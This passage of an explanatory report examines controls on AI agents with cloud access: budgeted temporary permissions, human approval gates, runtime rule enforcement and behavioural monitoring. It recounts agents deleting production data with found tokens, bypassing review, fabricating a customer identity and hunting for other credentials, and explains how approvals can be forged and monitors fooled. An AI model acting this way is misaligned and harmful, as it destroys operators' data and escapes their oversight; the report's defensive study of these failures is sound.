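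Removing pairs of permissions in advance seems to work only when the permissions already fit the task closely, and then there may be few pairs left to remove. Noyan suggests leaving both permissions in place and blocking the second once the agent has used the first. This would keep nearly all of the 57 tasks working, but Noyan has not tested it.

### Changing access during the task

If nobody can know the right permissions at the start, they have to change as the agent learns more. Progent, a system for controlling agents' privileges, expresses permissions as rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow "delete volume" only for volumes on a given list. A deterministic procedure checks every call against the rules. Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them, according to Parkinson and colleagues. If it removes access the agent needs,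 the task is delayed until an approver agrees to restore it.

MiniScope derives a hierarchy of permissions automatically, so least privilege does not depend on handwritten policies. Zabolotnii considers such permission checks a real guarantee at the point where the agent calls a tool, but notes that a permitted call can rest on outdated evidence. For example, an agent allowed to roll back the payment service might do so after an engineer has already fixed it.

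Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowed permissions expire after a set time and use up part of a budget that refills gradually. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before choosing, and saves budget by returning permissions early.

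The price depends partly on a permission's power. In the researchers' example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and changing settings or other people's access 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If *m* of these three are present, then

cost per minute = (sum of *h* × *w* over the borrowed permissions) ÷ (1 − *m*/3)

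where *w* is a permission's weight and *h* is a surcharge that starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. One of the three elements multiplies the price by 1.5 and two multiply it by 3. The system always refuses the third, whatever budget remains.

In a simulation, a coding agent with a budget of 600 units has to repair a failed build in a public code repository. It borrows read access to find the fault, adds write access to fix it, and then returns both. This uses 93 units, and the agent holds write access for six minutes. Borrowing both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240 units.

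In a second simulation, an attacker's hidden instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary read access to eight private repositories, but its budget doesn't cover a ninth. The system refuses both of its attempts to publish the code. By the second attempt, the budget has run out and the system has withdrawn the read access, but the session still counts as having handled sensitive data. The ban on handling sensitive data and publishing in the same session stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could access and for how long.

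These simulations show how the rules would operate, but the researchers chose the agent's behaviour. The main question they leave open is whether real agents would respond to how much of the budget each permission uses. The budget would also do little against fast damage. At the highest weight, holding a permission for the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took would use 1.35 units before any multiplier. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding powers whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval for each use. Their guarantees also assume that every credential the agent can use comes from the system that keeps the budget, but the token at PocketOS did not come from such a system.

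### Whether open-ended work needs an insider's access

Some researchers who study how to use AI systems without trusting them doubt that companies can keep agents' access narrow as agents take on more work. Companies use fixed, automatic limits to ensure that nothing a customer types can expose another customer's data. Their own engineers need much wider access, so companies rely on people to review code and approve sensitive commands. The researchers argue that an agent doing an engineer's whole job would need similar access, and that fixed limits could not cover everything it might do with that access. There may also be far more agents than engineers. Agents are only beginning to do this kind of work, and the researchers hold their prediction tentatively.

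The comparison with engineers also supports the opposite conclusion. Developers could release software faster if they all had full control of production systems, yet many companies don't allow it. These companies divide the work, and they could do the same with agents. One agent could write and test code in an isolated copy of the system and submit the change, and another with different permissions could deploy it. An agent can also request access to a single service or table a hundred times a day, which few employees would tolerate.

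A person or a program still has to answer those requests. Waiting for people slows the agent down, which will tempt companies to grant broad access again. If a program answers instead, it will make the errors that Noyan measured.

The objection is weaker for incident response, where agents need wide access mainly to read. An operator could give the payment-service agent broad read access, excluding stored secrets, and after the diagnosis grant it temporary permission to roll back one service. The objection is stronger for jobs such as moving every service to a new database, where the agent has to make changes across many services.

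### Harm within the permitted actions

The payment-service agent could roll back to the wrong release even if it has only the permissions its task requires. Narrower permissions can limit such mistakes, for instance by allowing a rollback only to the previous release, but that release may be faulty too.

Combinations of permissions are harder to judge. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. If its user logs in with a common type of broad token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. Researchers have shown that a malicious instruction in a public repository can lead such an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. A token that allowed only reading in that one repository would have prevented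 this and still let the agent do its task.

Other tasks require the combination. Moving private code into a public repository, for example, requires an agent to read private data and write to a public place. Under elastic least privilege, the agent could not do this in a session where it had also read untrusted text. A new session would not help if it needed the same three elements.

Dividing the work between agents can hide the problem, because one agent can read the private code and pass it to another to publish without either holding a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues make an agent and its helpers share one budget and one record of what they have handled, but their system cannot follow data that passes to an unrelated agent. For legitimate transfers, they suggest either a trusted process that cleans the data before handing it to a separate session, or an exception that the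 owner approves for that use.

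## Asking a person to approve the agent's actions

Whether an action is safe sometimes depends on facts that people know but haven't recorded. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent reopened a database that the security team had closed on purpose. An engineer who knew that would not have allowed it. A colleague might also know that a volume labelled "test-old" holds figures the finance team needs on Friday. Static checks and narrow permissions can't take such facts into account until somebody writes them down, but an approval gate lets a person who knows them apply them, provided that person sees the request in time.

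*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works. Developers cannot test an agent completely in advance, because nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take. People who review only the results miss errors, and some errors cannot be undone.

Approval also gives a company someone to hold accountable in a way that it cannot hold an agent. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on how teams deliver software, describes segregation of duties as a common regulatory requirement for software changes. Under this requirement, someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no individual controls the whole process. Accountability means little, though, if the approver had no chance to understand the request.

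### Forms of approval

In the simplest form of approval, the agent pauses before each action and one person allows or refuses it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a version of this called user confirmation. It also has return of control, which lets the person change the details or add information before the action runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes both. Return of control helps when the agent has chosen the right operation but the wrong target.

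A person can instead review a batch of staged changes, as on Railway's dashboard or in a Terraform plan. This interrupts the reviewer less often and shows how the changes fit together. Deleting an old release may look harmless on its own, but not when the same batch includes a risky upgrade, because engineers might need the old release to undo it. Batches suit planned work better than incidents, where the agent has to see the result of one change before it can propose the next.

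Two-person approval requires agreement from someone besides the engineer running the agent. That engineer may be in a hurry, or may have followed the agent's reasoning for an hour and accepted its mistake.

For the most serious actions, the approval can travel through a channel that the agent can neither read nor write. If the person's answer arrives as text in the agent's own session, a hijacked agent might forge it, or read a one-time code and use it. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, sets three conditions: the channel is outside the agent's environment, the agent cannot read or write it, and the approver proves their identity separately, for example with a fingerprint. Mouzouni compared the published security designs of four enterprise platforms with these conditions:

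| Platform | How the person's answer returns | Outside the agent's environment? | Closed to the agent? | Separate proof of identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | By email, then as data in the agent's workflow | Partly | No | No |
| Salesforce Agentforce | In the same conversation | No | No | No |
| AWS Bedrock | In the same API session | No | No | No |
| Google Vertex AI | In the same session, then passed to the model | No | No | No |

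Mouzouni's survey drew on documents and did not include attacks on the platforms, so he found that a barrier was missing but did not show that an agent can forge an approval. He is also promoting his own design, whose prototype rejected 100 wrong codes and a reused approval. AWS offers policy checks that the agent cannot bypass because they run outside its code. These checks allow or refuse an action, but they don't send it to a person through a separate channel.

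### What the reviewer needs to see

If Railway had asked PocketOS's founder to approve the deletion, he would have learned very little from a prompt that only repeated the agent's command and the volume's identifier. He would have needed to know that the volume was in production, that it held the live database, that deleting it would also delete its backups, and that the agent's task was in staging.

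Most of this information should come from the cloud's own records. If the PocketOS agent had written the approval request, it might well have repeated its wrong guess that the deletion would affect only staging.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, a person had approved the action based on an uninformative prompt. Such prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

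An agent's explanation can also make a bad action seem justified. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automated checker reads so that they can't lead the checker to a wrong decision, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A human reviewer does need to know the agent's reason for a change, but the approval prompt could show it separately from the facts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that approval prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that people be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If people can reject only single actions, an agent that is refused permission to delete a volume with one command might look for another way to delete it.

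Showing reviewers more detail about an agent's steps does not always help them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how to present those steps. The difficulties they found included built-in assumptions and reviewers' changing ideas of what counted as correct.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on AWS. The following February, the Financial Times linked the interruption to an AI agent, and Amazon blamed user error.

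Citing four people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, carry out certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) describes the normal rule as sign-off from two people.

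The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the December interruption was caused by "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual changes. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common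 with AI tools, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. It says it did this to learn from the event, which it considers minor. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. In March, after separate outages, Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

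The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts of the agent's access are compatible. The newspaper says the agent had its operator's permissions and nobody else had to approve the change, and Amazon says those permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but engineers seldom delete a live environment to change it, so it is less clear that one would have. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon's statement also does not make clear whether the engineer had switched off Kiro's authorisation requests or had approved one.

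Requiring approval restrains an agent only if its credentials don't let it act without that approval. For deletions, engineers could let the ops-agent role request a deletion but not perform one. A separate service would hold the permission to delete and use it only after someone other than the requester approved. Least privilege is still necessary, because an agent could bypass the approval step if it found another token that allows deletion, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the review on Railway's dashboard.

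### How closely people look

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%. By themselves, these rates show little about how carefully users review commands, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

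The August article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic now uses by default on several plans, blocked 89% of the same commands.

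This is strong evidence that people stop reading prompts, but weaker evidence about how an engineer would act when guarding her own production database. The testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. They also lacked the knowledge that makes human approval worth having, which is knowledge of an action's purpose and consequences. Anthropic sells the product that includes the automated check, and would benefit if customers stopped wanting prompts.

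Developers' own reports nevertheless support the same conclusion. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

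In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and changing production settings. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, so those who were careful with code were not much more careful when approving actions.

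Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how readily they approved actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what a change alters, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. It is unclear from the survey whether inspecting diffs made developers more careful or whether careful developers were more likely to inspect them.

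Even people who check an agent's work can miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An approver's confidence is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe.

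Most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, and the surveys rely on self-reports. Good measurements of engineers approving an agent's changes to their own live cloud systems would resolve much of the uncertainty, but none of these studies provides them.

### How many actions a person can review

If a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each one properly, reviewing them all would take about 67 hours. That is a full eight-hour day for more than eight people, and nobody could stay that attentive all day.

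Isolating the agent can reduce the reviewers' workload. Anthropic built a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Most commands inside it no longer need approval. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The same cut would leave the imaginary company with 320 reviews, which would take 10 hours and 40 minutes. The reduction would probably be smaller for operations agents, because much of their work changes things outside any sandbox.

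If the company sends only 5% of actions to a person, there are 100 reviews, which take 3 hours and 20 minutes. One engineer could do that. But the other 1,900 actions now go ahead unseen, so safety depends on the rule that chooses the 100. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that the rule sends to the reviewer, and *r* the share of those that the reviewer refuses. Then

share of harmful actions stopped = *s* × *r*

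In one test, Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If a company selected actions for review with a rule that missed the same share, *s* would be 0.83, and even a perfect reviewer would stop only 83% of such actions. A reviewer as inattentive as the paid testers would stop about 11%, so a good rule cannot make up for a reviewer who has stopped reading. The 11% is only an illustration, because it combines results from different tests.

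Better selection may also improve *r*. If ten of the 2,000 actions are harmful and the rule includes all ten in the 100 it sends for review, one request in ten is harmful instead of one in 200, which gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert. But the testers missed about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, so it would be sensible to divide the 100 among several people rather than give them to one person in one sitting.

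### Few gates, for serious actions

Critics of approval gates say that approving becomes routine. Users who tire of prompts also switch them off. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the damaging action was approved automatically. A company that asks users to approve every action may therefore get less human review than one that asks rarely.

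Defenders of approval gates reply that this is an argument against having too many of them. In a submission to the US government, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argued for asking people to approve only actions with a higher impact or greater uncertainty. Some evidence suggests that people look more closely at requests that seem to matter. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users surely rejected plans because of taste rather than danger, but they had at least read them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

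Approval can become routine for serious changes too. Many companies have sent large software changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team proposing the change. A review of financial firms, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, found that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and that some rejected none in 2019. DORA found that outside approval slowed software delivery, and found no evidence that a more formal outside approval process was associated with fewer failed changes.

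This research is older and concerns changes that people made. Teams may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will examine it, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, which would hide any benefit. An agent's change may also contain mistakes that a human author would have caught before submitting it, so the reviewer has more to find. Still, the findings count against the version of the reply in which approvals are rare and formal but the approver doesn't know the system. They count less against asking the engineer who runs the payment service whether to roll it back.

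It also matters who writes the selection rule. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. These rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. The participants had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

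A rule that relies on the agent's uncertainty would probably have failed at PocketOS, since the agent acted on its guess without checking. A rule that sends every volume deletion to a person would have caught the request if it applied at Railway's control plane, where deletion is a named operation. The same rule could miss a deletion inside a script if it applied to the commands an agent types instead. With any fixed list of serious operations, an agent could still do the same damage through a series of small permitted changes.

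Requiring approval can delay urgent repairs. If the payment service fails at three in the morning, the agent may have to delay a correct rollback until someone wakes up, and the system may change before that person answers. Operators could let an agent make narrow, easily reversed repairs without approval and still require it for deletions and changes to permissions.

Anthropic argues against routine prompts but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Operators who follow this advice could test how well their engineers review requests by occasionally showing them a dangerous one that will never run, as in the experiment with the paid testers, and counting how often they refuse it.

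## Blocking forbidden actions as the agent makes them

A person can look closely at perhaps a hundred actions a day, but runtime enforcement can test all 2,000. Its strongest advantage is that a rule running at the moment of the call can check the actual command, its target and a record of what the agent has done so far, whereas static checks and permissions deal with whole classes of actions.

The record matters because a harmful call can look the same as a harmless one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that the transaction lookup returned. In the second, an email contains an attacker's instruction, and the money goes to an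 account number that appears only in that email. Distinguishing the two runs requires a rule that checks the history as well as the payment.

### From request to decision

Suppose an operations agent asks to delete vol-12, an old staging volume. The enforcement software holds the request before it reaches the cloud. It reads the arguments, which here are the operation, the volume and the credential. It then looks up the history, meaning the task the operator set, the agent's earlier calls and their results.

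Next, the software evaluates every rule that applies to deleting volumes. If the call breaks none of them, the software lets it proceed. Otherwise, it can block the call, hold it until a person decides, or send the agent an explanation so that the agent can propose something else. The software adds the call, the decision and any result to the history, because later checks may depend on them.

Here is a rule that forbids deleting a volume unless a backup of it succeeded within the last hour:

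```
before delete_volume(v):
    if the backup service's records show that a backup of v
       succeeded within the last 60 minutes:
        allow
    otherwise:
        block, and tell the agent to back up v first
```

And here are two traces that end in the same call:

| Time | Safe trace | Unsafe trace |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent starts a backup of vol-12 | Agent starts a backup of vol-11 |
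| 14:06 | Backup of vol-12 succeeds | Backup of vol-11 succeeds |
| 14:20 | Agent asks to delete vol-12: **allow** | Agent asks to delete vol-12: **block** |

In the unsafe trace, the agent backed up the wrong volume. A looser rule that required only a successful backup of any volume in the last hour would have allowed the deletion. In the safe trace, the rule would have blocked the call if the agent had waited until 15:10, because the backup would have been 64 minutes old.

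Kekatos and colleagues write rules like this in a logic that can refer to particular objects and to elapsed time. In that style, the backup rule becomes

for every volume *v*: delete(*v*) → ◆≤60 min backup_succeeded(*v*)

where ◆ means "at some earlier moment". An existing program, MonPoly, can check a trace against such formulas, so engineers don't have to write new code for each rule.

Even a rule this short can go wrong. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume that also held the backups. A fresh backup on that volume would have satisfied the rule and then been deleted with everything else, so the rule should also require storing the backup elsewhere. The rule can also block a correct repair. If a disk is failing and no backup can finish, an agent that needs to replace the disk has to wait for a person to intervene.

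### AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language of the same name for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, some predicates and a response. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to act, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. The predicates are yes-or-no tests, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the model re-examine its plan, or carry out an action the rule's author chose in advance.

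In one of the researchers' examples, the trigger is a money transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. For the backup rule, the trigger would be deleting a volume, the predicate would be that there is no recent backup, and the response would be to stop.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. For code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and reported that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. According to their counts by category, the agent tried to run 422 programs, but in two categories none of its 58 programs contained the requested flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because those were harmless.

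With AgentSpec, the robot completed no hazardous tasks, down from as many as 79% in one category without it. Its completion rate for safe tasks also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The car obeyed the traffic rules in every test scenario. The checks added only milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues found no comparable measurement for the other runtime systems they reviewed.

These are good results for 2025, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, and an operator rarely has such a list. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the code cases, the rules caught 87% of the risky code. o1 saw no example cases for driving, and its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The results don't show whether the rules would stop an agent from deleting sensitive files, the category closest to PocketOS, because the agent's model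 refused all 30 of those instructions by itself.

AgentSpec has since appeared at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, according to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes two later systems that extend the idea. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of calls, and ProbGuard predicts whether an agent is heading for an unsafe state. The paper also points out a gap they share, which is that an agent can follow every rule and still make a change before establishing that the change is needed. For example, an operations agent might roll back a healthy release because of a misleading alert.

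Independent tests are scarce. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that researchers usually present an enforcement system together with its own benchmark. The rule checks tested in that paper had no significant effect. The test closest to cloud work is a demonstration in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), where a monitor decides whether an incident-response agent may create a checkpoint or carry out a destructive repair. The demonstration had only four runs with a small model, and the repairs were just entries in a ledger.

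### What the AARM specification adds

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what any enforcement system must do, whatever language its rules are written in, which gives companies a way to compare products before buying. The specification assumes that the model and the program around it may be compromised, so the decision to allow or block an action must be made outside them.

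AARM adds two options to the usual ones of allowing a call, denying it or asking a person. The system must also be able to modify a call, for instance by changing its parameters, or defer it when it lacks the information to decide. With the backup rule, deferral would help if the agent asked to delete vol-12 while its backup was still running. The system would hold the deletion and any later action that depended on its result, and let unrelated work continue. If the information doesn't arrive in time, the system must refuse the call by default.

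It also distinguishes actions that are always forbidden, such as dropping a production database, from actions that depend on context. For example, deleting other records might be fine if the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data". To decide, the system keeps a record of the original request, the earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. For each action, it writes a signed receipt that names the person, the agent and the rule involved, so that investigators can later detect tampering.

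In one of Errico's examples, which closely resembles PocketOS, an agent that is denied permission looks for other credentials instead of reporting the problem. AARM proposes comparing the action with the original request, and suggests a numerical measure of how far the two have drifted apart. This is closer to recognising odd behaviour than to applying a rule, and Errico lists working out an agent's intent as an unsolved problem.

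The AARM specification has gained some institutional support. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced in April 2026 that it had acquired AARM. The specification came from the security company Vanta, according to the Alliance's *Industry Leadership*. A draft called *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* makes it the runtime enforcement part of the Alliance's wider framework for agents. This support doesn't show that AARM works, and Errico reports no tests. He leaves builders of such systems to measure the delay they add.

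### After a block

Blocking a bad action doesn't finish the task, and *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) measured what agents do next. The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks in which an agent serves simulated customers under written company rules. The agents ran on two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

The 2,970 episodes covered three setups. In the simplest, the agent's calls went through unchecked. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that compared each proposed call with the company's rules. The third had a verifier without those rules. When a verifier rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try again, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected the third attempt, the call went through anyway, which happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with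 a verifier.

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke the rules. Yet the share of tasks that the agents completed without any violation stayed very low:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Of all tasks, completed without a violation | Completed, verifier with rules | Of all tasks, completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
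| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The 94.1% figure is measured per proposal, but a single violation that gets through makes the whole episode unsafe. Most violations in GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes involved made-up identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account it had no right to open.

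Sah and colleagues reported that GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate after a block was about 21% on airline tasks and near zero on retail tasks. In one successful recovery, an agent tried to change a customer's flights without checking who the customer was. After the verifier rejected the call, the agent asked for identification and finished the task properly. More often, the agents stalled or repeated themselves. Planning and checking together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the simplest setup.

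Dantas and colleagues conclude that operators should measure how many tasks finish safely, not only how many bad actions they block. This is sensible, but the results are weaker evidence that blocking itself makes tasks fail. The agents hardly ever completed a task safely even without the verifier. Episodes with a verifier rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. One of GPT-OSS-20B's zero results on retail tasks is based on only three rejections.

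The verifier was also a language model, with the same weaknesses as the agent it checked. Soteria's formal monitor, by contrast, raised the share of airline tasks completed without a violation, but in tests with stronger models. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing part of the verifier with ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result.

### Harmless runs that trigger a rule

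An explicit rule can also stop work that it should allow. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that formal monitors fired on 29.3% of benign runs. The figure comes from Kekatos and colleagues, and their account makes it less alarming for cloud operators but reveals another problem.

The evaluation checked five general rules against recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, office work and chat, without running any agents or blocking any actions. The rules barred agents from deleting things, turning off protections, moving money, sending data out or changing a device's settings without prior approval. They fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks involving GPT-4o, or 70.1%. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. With so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly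 lie between 22.0% and 37.8%.

The rules fired so often because each AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, who has no later chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore prohibited all payments, and it fired whenever a user had asked the agent to pay a bill. On the banking tasks, the five rules together fired on 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for automatic blocking.

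Using more of the history reduced false alarms. When the researchers replaced the general payment rule with one that fired only for payees absent from the account's earlier records, alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. Such a rule depends on its records being genuine. By planting one line that looked like a directory entry, the researchers made the monitor accept 94% of the payments it had flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The fix did not reduce detection or add false alarms.

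The definition of approval needs the same care. In one recorded attack from another benchmark, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The general rule counted the first call as approval and did not trigger, so an agent can satisfy this rule without consulting anyone.

The 29.3% figure therefore comes from applying general rules to traces that lack most of the relevant history. A cloud provider normally records when a request arrived, which credential made it and which resource it changed, so rules for operations agents could probably be more precise. None of these studies measured the false-alarm rate of such rules on a live cloud.

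### Calls that never reach the rule

Even a precise rule can't block a call that doesn't pass through it. If PocketOS had put the backup rule on a "delete volume" tool in its coding agent, the rule would never have run, because the agent bypassed its tools and called Railway's API directly. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) found this problem in every real runtime control it tested. Each one checked only the actions that crossed the point where it was placed, while others went ahead unchecked.

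Errico compares several places to put the check. A gateway between the agent and its tools is hard to bypass if the network forces all traffic through it, but it often lacks the user's original request. Software built into the agent's program has the most information about the task, but it only works if the program calls it every time. A check in the operating system is the hardest to evade, but it monitors low-level operations, where a request to delete a volume may look like any other encrypted web traffic. Errico recommends combining them.

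The provider can also enforce the rule at its own interface, since every deletion must go through it, regardless of which program sent the request or where it found the token. Amazon already does this with access policies. Zheng and colleagues go further by putting the safety condition into the write itself, so that the system checks it while making the change. In their database tests, this stopped every unsafe write of the kinds their conditions covered. For the backup rule, the provider also has the best records of which backups exist and where they are.

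The provider knows less about why the agent made the request. Railway could see a valid token and a production volume, but not that the agent's task was in staging. A rule that depends on the task has to run near the agent, or the agent's software has to tell the provider what the task is in a form the provider can trust. Customers also depend on the provider to offer the rules they need, as they do with tokens.

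The provider, though, could have blocked the PocketOS deletion without knowing the task. Railway could have had a rule against deleting any production volume whose only backups were on that volume. That would have stopped the request, but someone at Railway would have had to think of the rule in advance.

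## Watching the agent's behaviour for signs of trouble

An agent with wide access can do harm that no rule forbids. Suppose an agent that investigates slow payments is allowed to read the logs of every service. While looking into a memory problem, it reads the password-reset logs, then the support team's messages, then everything recorded about one customer. Its permissions allow each read, and no rule covers the combination. A reviewer would probably have approved any one of these reads on its own, but the sequence makes no sense for investigating a memory problem.

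Behavioural detection looks for agents misusing access they legitimately hold. In these cases the agent's credential is valid and the control plane accepts its calls, so only its behaviour can reveal the misuse.

### From records to a response

An operator first collects records from several places. The machine that runs the agent can log which files the agent opens and which programs it starts. The network can log which addresses the agent contacts and how much data it sends, and the control plane can log each request with the credential used to make it. At PocketOS, the user's machine could have recorded the agent opening a file unrelated to its task, and Railway could have recorded the deletion, but somebody would have had to link the two records.

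Software then has to tie each record to one agent and one task. This is difficult when an agent uses somebody else's credential, because a control-plane log that identifies callers by their token would record the deletion under the token owner's name. Giving every agent its own identity helps, but not if the agent finds another token and uses it.

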